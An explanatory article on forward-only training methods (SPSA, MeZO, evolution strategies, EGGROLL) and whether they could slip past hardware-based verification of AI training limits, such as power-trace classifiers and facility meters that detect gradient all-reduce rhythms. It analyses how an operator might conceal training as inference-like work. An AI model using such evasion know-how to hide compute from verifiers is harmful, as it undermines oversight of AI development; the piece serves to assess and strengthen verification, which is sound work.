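# Training AI models without backpropagation, and whether it would escape hardware-based verification

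## What do verifiers look for, and why would training without backpropagation matter?

Backpropagation is the standard method for training neural networks, the programs behind nearly all current AI systems, and practically every large AI model in use today was trained with it. A network contains a very large number of adjustable values. Backpropagation passes the network's errors backward, from output to input, to calculate how a small change to each value would affect those errors. Some other training algorithms only run the network forward and learn from how well it scored, while others adjust each part of the network using nearby signals. For a long time, most researchers believed that such methods would not work on models of modern size.

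These alternatives have recently become relevant to policy because several proposals would limit the training of very large AI models by law or treaty. Such limits are of little use unless someone can check compliance. During training, chips draw power in a certain rhythm, fill their memory and exchange data at regular moments, and many of the proposed checks rely on detecting these patterns. Most of the patterns come from backpropagation, so training a model by another method might not produce them.

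### The verifier and the operator

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, framed the problem mostly as it is still framed today. Governments may need to enforce rules on AI development within their borders and verify that other countries are keeping an agreement. In Shavit's scheme, chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, and the developer would give an inspector a transcript of the training run that accounts for those snapshots. Governments would also track specialised chips so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

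The EU AI Act attaches duties to training runs above a set number of operations, as did a 2023 US executive order that the next administration revoked in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that both accepted the developer's own figures without verification. Ansari also sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness. Software that uses hardware statistics to distinguish training from other work can be deployed now if the operator cooperates. Power metering can also be deployed now for coarse detection, but counting operations securely on the chip still needs research.

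*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification that could back each other up. Three are technical (security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and analog sensors such as power meters) and three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence). The paper says inspectors must check both that declared computing was what the operator says it was and that no other large-scale computing took place, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. An undeclared training run on declared chips is the difficult case for hardware monitoring.

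Verification is difficult because the same chips that train a model can also run it afterwards for customers, which engineers call inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, summarise a proposal by Scher and colleagues that would monitor and restrict training above certain thresholds, or prohibit it, while allowing inference. The verifier would have to tell the two apart on hardware someone else controls. Rahman and Tajdari consider two parties that might try to prevent this. A cloud tenant rents chips and controls only the programs running on them, so the cloud company can do the checking. A hardware operator owns the data centre and controls all of its software, and could send an outside regulator false readings unless the chips had tamper-resistant reporting.

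*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the operator declares what a chip is running and the verifier, who does not trust the declaration, checks that it runs nothing else. The verifier can collect examples of training and of permitted work and fit a classifier that separates them. Or the verifier can record only the permitted work and raise an alarm at whatever departs from it, which Kimpson calls a signature check. Only the classifier requires some idea of what training looks like, and that difference could determine whether the verifier detects an unfamiliar training method.

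### One step of ordinary training

A network's weights are its adjustable values. A large language model has billions of them, arranged in matrices. In training, the model receives text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is a number that measures how wrong the predictions were. The gradient lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Moving each weight a small distance in the direction opposite to its gradient usually lowers the loss. A training run repeats these steps many thousands of times.

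Each step begins with the forward pass, which computes the predictions. Nearly all of its arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Suppose N tokens enter a layer as an N × P matrix A, and the layer's weights form a P × M matrix B. The output C = AB has N × M entries. Each entry takes P multiplications and about as many additions, so the layer requires 2NPM floating-point operations (FLOP). Since the layer has P × M weights, the forward pass takes 2 FLOP per weight per token.

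The backward pass computes the gradient, starting from the loss L and going back layer by layer. By the time it reaches this layer, the chips already have ∂L/∂C, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Two more multiplications follow:

∂L/∂B = Aᵀ(∂L/∂C)

∂L/∂A = (∂L/∂C)Bᵀ

Here ∂L/∂B is the gradient for the layer's own weights, and ∂L/∂A is the error signal that the preceding layer needs to repeat the procedure. Computing each takes 2NPM FLOP, so together they take 4 FLOP per weight per token, twice as much as the forward pass. This derivation comes from *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model. The forward and backward passes together take 6 FLOP per weight per token. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* states the same result for a whole run as C ≈ 6PD, where C is now the total computation, P the number of weights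 in the model and D the number of tokens.

This count leaves out attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. In a model with an internal width of 4,096, attention takes more compute than the rest of the model only for texts longer than about 32,000 tokens. Its backward pass also takes twice as much compute as its forward pass, so including it would not change the proportion.

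The backward pass also requires more memory. The formula for ∂L/∂B contains A, the layer's input during the forward pass, so the chips must store such intermediate values until the backward pass uses them. For a model with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and a batch of 4 million tokens, How To Scale Your Model estimates that this takes 84 terabytes if the operator discards nothing. Operators can store only some of the values and recompute the rest, which adds still more arithmetic to the step.

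A large training run splits each batch across many chips. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the tokens. In a step called the all-reduce, the chips then exchange gradients over the network and add them up, so that each chip has the total. The optimizer update then changes the weights identically on every copy. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and uses them to set the size of the change.

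For a model with 8 billion weights, each token takes 16 billion FLOP in the forward pass and 32 billion in the backward pass, or 48 billion in total. A step on 4 million tokens takes 1.92 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would finish in about half a second. The all-reduce combines 8 billion gradient entries, or 16 gigabytes per copy at two bytes each. The optimizer update needs only about a dozen operations per weight, less than a millionth of the step's arithmetic, but it must fetch four numbers for every weight (the weight, its gradient and the two averages). At four bytes each, that is 128 gigabytes. Training on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, two thirds of it in backward passes. Using the finished model to process as many tokens would take 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

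### What the phases look like from outside

In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the power draw of individual GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, ten times a second. Their data include 1,788 runs of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. In each training step, the forward pass draws high power for a short time. The backward pass lasts longer and its power varies more, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its doing two multiplications per layer while the forward pass does one.

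Seeing the optimizer update clearly takes a faster instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 GPU and sampled it ten million times a second. Of all the phases, the update made training stand out most, because it produced a brief, deep dip in power. They attribute the dip to memory bandwidth, since the chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle while it moves all those stored numbers in and out of memory.

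The all-reduce is visible from much further away, because thousands of chips stop calculating at the same moment. For example, a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating, according to *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), which describes equipment built to shield the electricity grid from such swings. On a smaller scale, *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports power fluctuations consistent with the same alternation while a 70-billion-weight model was fine-tuned across several machines. Computing usually takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, according to profiling studies that *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) uses for a statistical model of training power.

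Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built on that model. They propose detecting the rhythm, roughly one cycle a second, with a meter on the whole facility's power supply, where the operator cannot tamper with it. So far they have tested this only on simulated power traces. They acknowledge that other loads with a similar cycle would also set off the meter, because it detects a periodic schedule rather than training itself.

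Verifiers can look at more than power use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls fast links between chips a key requirement for training the most advanced systems, so verifiers could also inspect the network. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) tests measurements of timing and memory use for cases where the verifier can trust neither the GPU nor its host computer.

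Inference consists only of forward passes. No error is sent back, so there are no gradients to add up and the weights don't change. In the 405 serving runs that Wang and colleagues recorded, power alternates between two phases. Prefill processes a whole prompt at once and draws a lot of power. Decode produces the answer token by token and draws less, spending much of its time waiting for memory. Chips that share one large model also exchange data during inference, but the data are intermediate results of the forward pass, not gradients.

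| Phase | Work in one step of the 8-billion-weight example | Physical trace | Part of inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | Short interval of high power | Yes |
| Backward pass | 1.28 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | Longer, more variable interval of power; memory full of intermediate values | No |
| All-reduce | 16 gigabytes of gradients per copy | Simultaneous fall in power across the chips; burst of network traffic | No |
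| Optimizer update | About 10¹¹ FLOP, 128 gigabytes read per copy | Brief, deep dip in a single chip's power | No |

### If no backward pass takes place

Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier on nine counters that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, read once a second. They argue that it works because a backward pass takes about twice the operations of a forward pass, so it switches more transistors and uses more energy. For the same number of tokens, training needs three times the energy of inference. An evader, whether a cloud tenant or the hardware operator, can spread the extra energy over time or train less, but in their view cannot get rid of it "without eliminating the step of updating the weights".

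This describes backpropagation well, though the factor of three is per token, so a verifier cannot infer it from power measurements without knowing how many tokens the chips have processed. The last step of the argument is weaker because it assumes that a weight update requires a backward pass. An update needs some estimate of which way to move the weights. Backpropagation supplies a very good estimate with little compute, but an algorithm can also estimate the direction from forward passes. Such an algorithm would train the model while the chips mostly did the kind of work they do in inference. It would still have to write new weights into memory now and then, so some trace of the update might remain. However, the premise about energy would no longer apply as Rahman and Tajdari state it.

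Three families of methods could fit this description, at least in part. Evolution strategies and other kinds of zeroth-order optimization make small random changes to the weights, measure how the loss or reward responds, and update the weights accordingly. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu et al., 2025) fine-tuned all the weights of billion-weight language models this way. Forward-only and local learning rules train each layer or block from signals available near it, so no error has to travel back through the whole network. Other methods improve a model without any gradient-based change to its weights, for instance by searching for better instructions for it or merging existing models.

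Cognizant (2026), the company behind the work of Qiu and colleagues, says a practical advantage of evolution strategies is that they require no gradient synchronization across machines. If that is right, they eliminate the ordinary all-reduce as well as the backward pass, and so remove the signal that a meter outside the building was supposed to detect.

Whether this weakens verification depends on whether such methods can produce capable models, how much more computation than usual they would need, and whether a verifier would notice them. An operator gains little from an inconspicuous method that needs a thousand times as many chips, or from an efficient one that any power meter would reveal. Separate groups of researchers have studied capability and detection. Those who develop the methods have mostly measured accuracy, speed and memory without considering concealment, while those who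 study detection have concentrated on disguised backpropagation.

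## How can a network be trained with forward passes alone?

Training a network requires working out which way to move each weight. The most direct way to do this without a backward pass is to raise one weight slightly and run the network, then lower it and run the network again, and compare the two losses. Doing this for every weight gives the full gradient but takes two forward passes per weight, or 16 billion passes before the first update for a model with 8 billion weights. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) traces this approach to Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1952.

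In 1992 James Spall published a way to estimate the gradient with much less computation. It changes all the weights at once in a random direction and needs two forward passes, however many weights the model has. MeZO and evolution strategies both use versions of this method, and researchers have since applied them to language models with billions of weights.

### Two losses and one random direction

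Spall's estimate goes by the name of simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). Let w stand for the list of all weights, L for the loss, z for a random direction and ε for a small step size. The estimate of the gradient is then

ĝ = z × [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / 2ε

The direction z contains one random number per weight. The fraction is the slope of the loss along z, and multiplying it by z turns that single number into an estimate for every weight. A training step runs as follows:

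1. Draw a batch of data and a random direction z.
2. Add εz to the weights, run the batch forward and record the loss.
3. Subtract 2εz, which puts the weights equally far out on the other side, and record the loss on the same batch.
4. Add εz to restore the original weights.
5. Divide the difference between the losses by 2ε, multiply z by the result, and move the weights a small distance in the opposite direction.

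Suppose a model multiplies three inputs by the weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and adds up the products. For the inputs (1, 2, 3) its output is 0.4. If the right answer is 1, the squared-error loss is 0.36. Now let z = (1, −1, 1) and ε = 0.1. Adding εz to the weights gives (0.6, −0.3, 0.2), with an output of 0.6 and a loss of 0.16. Subtracting εz from the original weights gives (0.4, −0.1, 0), with an output of 0.2 and a loss of 0.64. The slope along z is (0.16 − 0.64)/0.2 = −2.4, so the estimated gradient is −2.4z = (−2.4, 2.4, −2.4). With a learning rate of 0.02, the update adds (0.048, −0.048, 0.048) to the original weights, and the loss falls from 0.36 to 0.25.

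The true gradient is (−1.2, −2.4, −3.6), so the update moved the second weight the wrong way. A step using the true gradient with the same learning rate would have cut the loss to 0.07. The SPSA step still reduced the loss because the slope it measured along z was correct. Other directions produce different errors, and averaging the estimates over directions removes them. The table lists every direction whose entries are 1 or −1, leaving out exact opposites.

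| Direction z | Loss at w + 0.1z | Loss at w − 0.1z | Slope along z | Slope × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1) | 0.16 | 0.64 | −2.4 | (−2.4, 2.4, −2.4) |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.00 | 1.44 | −7.2 | (−7.2, −7.2, −7.2) |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (−1, 1, 1) | 0.04 | 1.00 | −4.8 | (4.8, −4.8, −4.8) |

The last column averages to (−1.2, −2.4, −3.6), which equals the true gradient. A real training run can test only a tiny share of the possible directions, so its estimates are noisy, and noisier for larger models.

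### MeZO

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) adapted SPSA to large language models under the name MeZO. Ordinary SPSA needs twice the memory of inference, because z has as many entries as the model has weights. Computers generate random numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed always produces the same sequence. MeZO therefore stores only the seed and regenerates z four times per step, three times to perturb and restore the weights and once to update them.

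This also makes the record of a training run very small. The seed determines every direction, so the record needs only the seed and one slope per step. Malladi and colleagues calculate that the record of 20,000 training steps on a model with 66 billion weights would take up less than 0.1 megabytes. Anyone with the original model can use this record to rebuild the trained one without running the model or having the training data.

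A MeZO step uses two forward passes, which take 4 FLOP per weight per token. This is less than the 6 FLOP that backpropagation takes for a forward and a backward pass on the same batch, but a MeZO run needs many more steps.

Researchers disagree on how many directions each step should average. In brief tests, Malladi and colleagues found one direction the most efficient choice for a given number of forward passes. Chaubard and colleagues found many directions more efficient on a 13-billion-weight model. With 160 directions per step and larger batches, they needed only 80 steps and reached higher accuracy on a sentiment task than MeZO had with about as many forward passes. Their version also suits large clusters better because the forward passes within a step are independent and can run on different chips at the same time.

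Chaubard and colleagues then added one forward pass per step with the weights unperturbed. This gives three losses along the same line, which are enough to estimate the loss's curvature as well as its slope. Their method takes smaller steps in sharply curved directions, which made training more stable.

A network can also compute the slope along z exactly, in a single pass, by carrying derivatives forward through the layers with the ordinary values. That requires keeping z in memory, which raises memory use to slightly more than twice that of inference. According to Malladi and colleagues, earlier attempts to train networks this way had limited success.

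MeZO uses only the two scores, so the loss does not need a derivative. Backpropagation cannot directly optimize accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves accuracy the same and occasionally makes it jump. Malladi and colleagues trained models directly on accuracy with MeZO, although the ordinary loss gave better results.

### Evolution strategies

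Evolution strategies (ES) evaluate a population of perturbed models before each update. Researchers developed them in the 1970s. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) brought them to deep learning at OpenAI, training networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The aim is usually to maximise a score F, such as a game's final result, so each update adjusts the weights to increase F.

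The method replaces F(w) with the average score of many models scattered around w:

J(w) = E[F(w + σz)]

Each entry of z comes from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, σ sets how far the models scatter, and E denotes the average over all possible z. This blurs the score. Even if F jumps between right and wrong answers, J changes smoothly, and its gradient has a simple form:

∇J(w) = (1/σ) E[F(w + σz) z]

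No derivative of F appears on the right-hand side. With a population of N models, the update is

w ← w + α × (1/Nσ) × (F₁z₁ + F₂z₂ + … + F_N z_N)

where α is the learning rate, zᵢ is the perturbation of model i and Fᵢ is its score. High-scoring models pull the weights toward their own perturbations.

In practice, Salimans and colleagues evaluated perturbations in mirrored pairs, z and −z. Such a pair gives the SPSA estimate with its sign reversed, because ES maximizes a score while SPSA minimizes a loss. In the three-weight example, the scores are the negative losses, −0.16 and −0.64. The sum F₁z₁ + F₂z₂ is then −0.16z + 0.64z = 0.48z, and dividing by Nσ = 0.2 gives 2.4z, compared with −2.4z for SPSA.

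Implementations also adjust the raw scores. Salimans and colleagues replaced them with ranks so that one extreme result could not dominate the update. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* used neither ranking nor mirrored pairs. It rescaled each round's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and used a population of only 30 for models with billions of weights.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that, as models grow, the expected ES update converges to the gradient that backpropagation calculates, provided that the perturbation size σ shrinks faster than one over the square root of the number of weights. The update from any one population is still a noisy estimate of that gradient.

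### Exchanging scores instead of gradients

The members of a population can run on different machines, called workers in the ES literature. To compute the update, each worker needs every score and every perturbation. A perturbation is as large as the model, so sending one would take as much traffic as sending a gradient. Salimans and colleagues avoided this by giving all workers the same list of random seeds at the start. After each round, a worker sends only its score. The others regenerate its perturbation from its seed, and all workers compute the same update. Salimans and colleagues ran as many as 1,440 workers this way.

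In the 8-billion-weight example, ordinary training combines 16 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients from each copy of the model at every step. If an ES run uses a population of 8,192 and sends each score as a four-byte number, the scores total 32 kilobytes, about half a million times less. That total would be the same for a model a hundred times larger.

The scores can take up even less space. Sarkar and colleagues built a system that records only which model in each mirrored pair did better, or whether they tied, and packs five of these results into one byte. A population of 8,192 models forms 4,096 pairs, so its results would fit in less than a kilobyte.

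These figures cover only the exchange that replaces the all-reduce. ES saves traffic only between complete copies of the model. Chips that share one copy of a large model still exchange intermediate results during every forward pass, as they do in inference.

Some implementations also send the weights. *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026) describes one in which every worker receives the current weights at the start of each round and returns only seeds and scores. With 8 billion two-byte weights, each worker receives 16 gigabytes per round.

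### Why plain ES is slow on GPUs

GPUs calculate much faster than they can fetch data from memory. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes in that time, so it must do about 300 operations per byte to stay fully occupied. Inference reaches this ratio by batching, in which the chip fetches a weight matrix once and applies it to many inputs. Sarkar and colleagues calculate that 324 inputs are enough for a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns.

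Plain ES breaks this arrangement because every member of the population has its own weight matrices. If each member processes one input at a time, the chip has to fetch an entire matrix for each input and does less than one operation per byte, so its arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. A larger population doesn't help, since every new member adds another set of matrices. Storage is also a problem, because 8,192 copies of an 8-billion-weight model would occupy 131 terabytes.

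One way around this is to give each member hundreds of inputs, so that the chip can reuse that member's matrices. Earlier work on language models, including *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, took this approach, which limited it to about a hundred or fewer different perturbations per update.

### EGGROLL

Sarkar and colleagues found a way to give every input its own perturbation at almost the speed of inference. Their algorithm, EGGROLL, restricts the form of each perturbation. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, plain ES draws a perturbation E with m × n independent random entries. EGGROLL draws two narrow random matrices, U with m rows and V with n rows, each with only r columns, and multiplies them:

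E = UVᵀ/√r

The number r is the rank of the perturbation, and r = 1 is usually enough. U and V are then single columns. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, they contain 16,384 numbers in total, while a full perturbation would contain 67 million.

The gain in speed comes from an identity. When the perturbed matrix multiplies an input x, the result separates into two terms:

(W + σE)x = Wx + (σ/√r) U(Vᵀx)

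The first term uses the same W for the whole population, so the chip can compute it for all members in one large multiplication, as it does in ordinary inference. Only the second term differs between members. With r = 1, Vᵀx is a single number, and the second term is the column U multiplied by that number and by σ.

For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let x = (1, 1), U = (1, −1), V = (2, 1) and σ = 0.1. The shared part is Wx = (3, 7). Since Vᵀx = 3, the correction is 0.1 × 3 × (1, −1) = (0.3, −0.3), and the result is (3.3, 6.7). Building the perturbed matrix first, with the rows (1.2, 2.1) and (2.8, 3.9), and multiplying it by x gives the same result. For matrices 8,192 wide, the correction adds about 0.03% to the arithmetic, and a batch of 352 inputs, each with a different perturbation, keeps the chip busy.

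Language-model servers already do similar calculations. Many customers use their own variants of one base model, each made up of the shared weights plus a low-rank correction called a LoRA adapter. Serving software such as vLLM can run many adapters in one batch. Sarkar and colleagues used vLLM for some of their training runs, with perturbations in place of adapters.

In the reported timings, EGGROLL is more than a hundred times faster than plain ES at large population sizes and reaches up to 91% of the throughput of pure inference. The timings cover a single linear layer 8,192 wide, on one GPU, with the random numbers generated beforehand. The 91% is close to an upper limit, because a full training run must also generate random numbers, exchange scores and update the weights.

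Larger experiments support the claim that big populations are practical. When the group fine-tuned RWKV-7, a model with 7 billion weights, eight GPUs could generate 8,192 answers in parallel. RWKV-7 is a recurrent network, so its memory use does not grow with the length of an answer. Transformers, which are more common, store data about every earlier token and would leave less memory for parallel answers.

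### Why the total update is not low-rank

Each EGGROLL perturbation covers only a narrow set of changes to a matrix. With r = 1, every row of the perturbation is a multiple of the same row. But the update is a weighted sum of all the perturbations, and such a sum can have a much higher rank than its parts. For instance, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) has rank 1, and so does the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), but their sum has rank 2, the maximum for its size. In general, N perturbations of rank r give an update whose rank is the smallest of Nr, m and n. A population of 8,192 can therefore change an 8,192-wide matrix in every possible direction, even with r = 1. In LoRA training, by contrast, the rank of the total change cannot exceed the rank of the adapter.

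Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that, for a matrix 4,096 wide, restricting perturbations to rank one adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance, the random error already present in plain evolution strategies (ES).

They also found that, at a finite rank and perturbation size, the average EGGROLL update need not follow the gradient of the blurred score. They constructed a small example in which the update pushes the weights away from the best solution. The discrepancy vanishes when the score is a quadratic function of the weights, and otherwise shrinks as perturbations get smaller or the rank increases.

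To see whether this matters in language models, Kaya and Hashemi perturbed blocks of 256 weights in a 0.6-billion-weight model. The average of 8,192 EGGROLL directions pointed almost the same way as the gradient from backpropagation, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 (1 would be perfect agreement). Raising the rank made little difference. The test shows that the method estimates the right direction, but it provides little evidence of how accurate one population's estimate would be when all the weights vary at once, because each block had far fewer weights than the number of directions tried.

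### Memory

Forward-only training needs only the weights out of everything that the chips hold in ordinary training. It can discard each intermediate value as soon as the next layer has used it, and it never computes a gradient by working backward. In the 8-billion-weight example, the weights take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, while ordinary training needs 128 gigabytes before counting intermediate values.

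Malladi and colleagues tested OPT, a family of open language models, and found that fine-tuning with Adam needed up to 12 times as much memory as MeZO. On one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, MeZO could train a model with 30 billion weights, while Adam could train only one with 2.7 billion. Chaubard and colleagues put the memory needed for the 30-billion-weight model at about 600 gigabytes with Adam and 60 gigabytes with SPSA.

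Both comparisons flatter forward-only training somewhat, because neither saved memory in backpropagation by recomputing intermediate values, though both papers acknowledge that option.

Perturbing the weights takes a little extra memory. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* changes the weights one layer at a time and temporarily stores a block of random numbers the size of that layer. Chaubard and colleagues use directions whose entries are only 1 or −1, which need just one bit per weight. For one layer of a 13-billion-weight model, this takes about 100 megabytes.

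The optimizer's running averages are optional, and plain MeZO and ES have none. Malladi and colleagues also describe a version of Adam that recomputes its averages from past losses and seeds, and *AdaMeZO* (2026) presents another Adam-style method that doesn't store them. Sarkar and colleagues, however, used extra memory to keep Adam's averages in one experiment with a model whose weights were 8-bit integers. A forward-only run can therefore have the small memory footprint of inference, though some runs use more.

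### The weights still have to change

Every method described here writes new weights to memory after each round. MeZO rewrites them four times per step, three times to perturb and restore them and once to update them. For 8 billion two-byte weights, each rewrite reads 16 gigabytes and writes 16 gigabytes, so the four rewrites move 128 gigabytes per step. An Adam update reads the same amount in the same example. MeZO avoids the backward pass but still has a phase in which the chip mainly moves weights in and out of memory.

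EGGROLL computes the corrections separately, so it changes the stored weights only once per round, after evaluating the whole population. With rank-one perturbations, the update to each matrix is a matrix multiplication that takes 2 FLOP per weight for each member. For 8,192 members and 8 billion weights, that comes to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or about a third of a second on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

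The computation needed to rebuild the update from seeds explains why an operator might not use the seed-sharing scheme in its pure form. Suppose a thousand such chips each hold a full copy of the model and divide up the population, and each member processes about 500 tokens. The forward passes would take about 0.16 seconds, and rebuilding the whole update on every chip would take twice as long. The rebuilding time matters less when each member writes an answer thousands of tokens long.

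The alternative is to compute the update once and send out the result. In the vLLM-based system of Sarkar and colleagues, one process calculates the new weights and broadcasts them to all copies of the model over the direct links between GPUs. Chaubard and colleagues collect the losses on one GPU, update the model there and distribute it to the rest. Both systems use almost no bandwidth for the scores, but they transfer data the size of the whole model after every update.

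Such transfers can be infrequent. Kaya and Hashemi used EGGROLL on two GPUs to train a 14-billion-weight model on mathematics problems, and made 200 updates in about 29 hours, or one every nine minutes on average. Ordinary training in the thousand-chip example updates the weights about twice a second.

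## Why does the cost rise with the size of the model?

A forward-only training step takes less computation than a backpropagation step, but it moves the weights in a mostly random direction. The random part grows with the number of weights, and reducing it takes more forward passes. In the worst case, the number of passes needed to match backpropagation is proportional to the number of weights, which would rule out forward-only training for any large model. Fine-tuning real language models takes fewer passes than this, but the evidence for pretraining, in which a model learns from scratch, is much less favourable.

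### One random direction among many

The cosine of the angle between an update and the true gradient measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the earlier example with three weights, the four directions in the table gave estimates with cosines of 0.31, 0.93, 0 and 0.62, or 0.46 on average. A random direction gives a fairly good estimate of the gradient when there are only three weights.

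Now suppose the model has d weights, and the random direction z has d independent entries from a standard normal distribution. Since z has no preferred direction, the axes can be rotated so that the first one lies along the gradient. Only the first entry of z is then useful, and its size is typically about 1. The other entries are just as large, and together they give z a length of about √d. SPSA multiplies z by the measured slope, which reverses any direction that points the wrong way, so the cosine is the absolute value of the first entry divided by √d. The absolute value of a standard normal number averages √(2/π), or about 0.8. Therefore

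expected cosine ≈ √(2/(πd))

The formula does not depend on the loss function. *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared such estimates with exact gradients in two settings, and the measurements matched the formula in both. For pretraining a language model with about 350 million weights, the formula predicts a cosine of 0.00004, which means the estimate is within 0.003 degrees of a right angle to the gradient. For LoRA fine-tuning of the same model, which trains only about 790,000 adapter weights, it predicts 0.0009.

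Training progress falls faster than the cosine does. If the loss curves equally in every direction, the best step along any line reduces the loss in proportion to the square of the slope along that line. The reduction from the best step along the estimate is therefore the reduction from the best step along the gradient multiplied by the squared cosine. The squared cosine averages 1/d, so a model with 350 million weights would need about 350 million random steps to make as much progress as one exact gradient step.

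### Averaging over a population

Averaging the estimates from N independent directions keeps the part that points along the gradient and cancels some of the rest. The squared error, relative to the squared length of the gradient, is about d/N, and the cosine becomes roughly

1/√(1 + d/N)

For a model with a billion weights and a population of a million, counting each mirrored pair once, d/N is 1,000 and the cosine is about 0.03. The table covers other populations for the same model. The figures in its last column are again based on the assumption of equal curvature in every direction.

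| Directions averaged | Relative squared error | Cosine | Progress compared with an exact gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33 million | 0.0002 | 1 in 33 million |
| 8,192 | 122,000 | 0.003 | 1 in 122,000 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.03 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 0.71 | 1 in 2 |

Picking the best member of the population works far less well than averaging. *Hyper-ES* (2026) points out that almost every member of a population of practical size lies close to 90 degrees from the direction that reduces the loss. In a model with a billion weights, even the best of a million random directions would have a cosine below 0.0002 with that direction, compared with 0.03 for the average of all of them.

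EGGROLL hardly changes these figures. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, Kaya and Hashemi derived the relative squared error of an average over N perturbations of rank r, assuming that the score changes linearly over the range of the perturbations:

[mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r] / N

The first term, mn, is the number of weights in the matrix. The term with r is the penalty for low rank. For rank-one perturbations of a matrix 4,096 wide, this penalty is the 0.098% mentioned earlier. EGGROLL reduces the computation needed to test each direction, but it doesn't reduce the number of directions needed either. When a run perturbs many matrices at once, each perturbation also adds noise to the estimates for the others, and the total error again grows with the total number of perturbed weights.

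*Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) tested this relationship on small recurrent networks. Doubling the number of directions halved the variance, as expected. The researchers also divided a model into separate networks called experts, each with its own data and its own loss, so that perturbing one expert adds no noise to another's estimate. With four experts, the variance should fall by a factor of 4.00 in theory, and it fell by a factor of 4.02. A developer could therefore enlarge a model by adding experts of a fixed size without making the estimates noisier. But the experts cannot learn a shared representation of all the data.

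### Quadratic growth

Chaubard and colleagues conclude that, for a single undivided model, the computation per step must grow with the square of the number of weights. Keeping the error constant requires testing a number of directions proportional to the number of weights, and the computation needed to test each direction is also proportional to the number of weights. The computation for an ordinary training step on a fixed batch grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

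Suppose a model with a billion weights tests a million directions per step, using two forward passes over 100 tokens for each. That takes 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 17 times as much as an ordinary step on 4 million tokens. A model with 10 billion weights needs 10 million directions to reach the same cosine of 0.03. Its step takes 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 170 times as much as an ordinary step for that larger model on 4 million tokens.

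Leaving out the backward pass saves too little to offset this. Two forward passes take two thirds of the computation of an ordinary step. In practice, Ma and colleagues found that the forward-only estimate took 66% as long as a step with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The saving allows 1.5 times as many steps with the same computation, whatever the size of the model.

Skipping the gradient can save only a limited amount of computation per step, because an exact gradient takes little work to compute. *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011) describes a result from the early 1980s that a program can compute all the derivatives of a function with at most about four times the work of computing the function itself. According to the paper, this observation pushed methods without derivatives out of practical use for decades.

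An operator with a fixed compute budget must also choose between better updates and more of them. When Chaubard and colleagues trained an 8-million-weight model for about 150 GPU-hours, it reached the same loss with 1,024 directions per step as with 64.

### The classical bounds

Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) proved that methods based on random directions usually need at most d times as many iterations as gradient methods, where d is the number of parameters. Their main results cover convex functions, which have no separate local minima. The proof limits how badly these methods can perform, but it leaves open whether another algorithm could do better.

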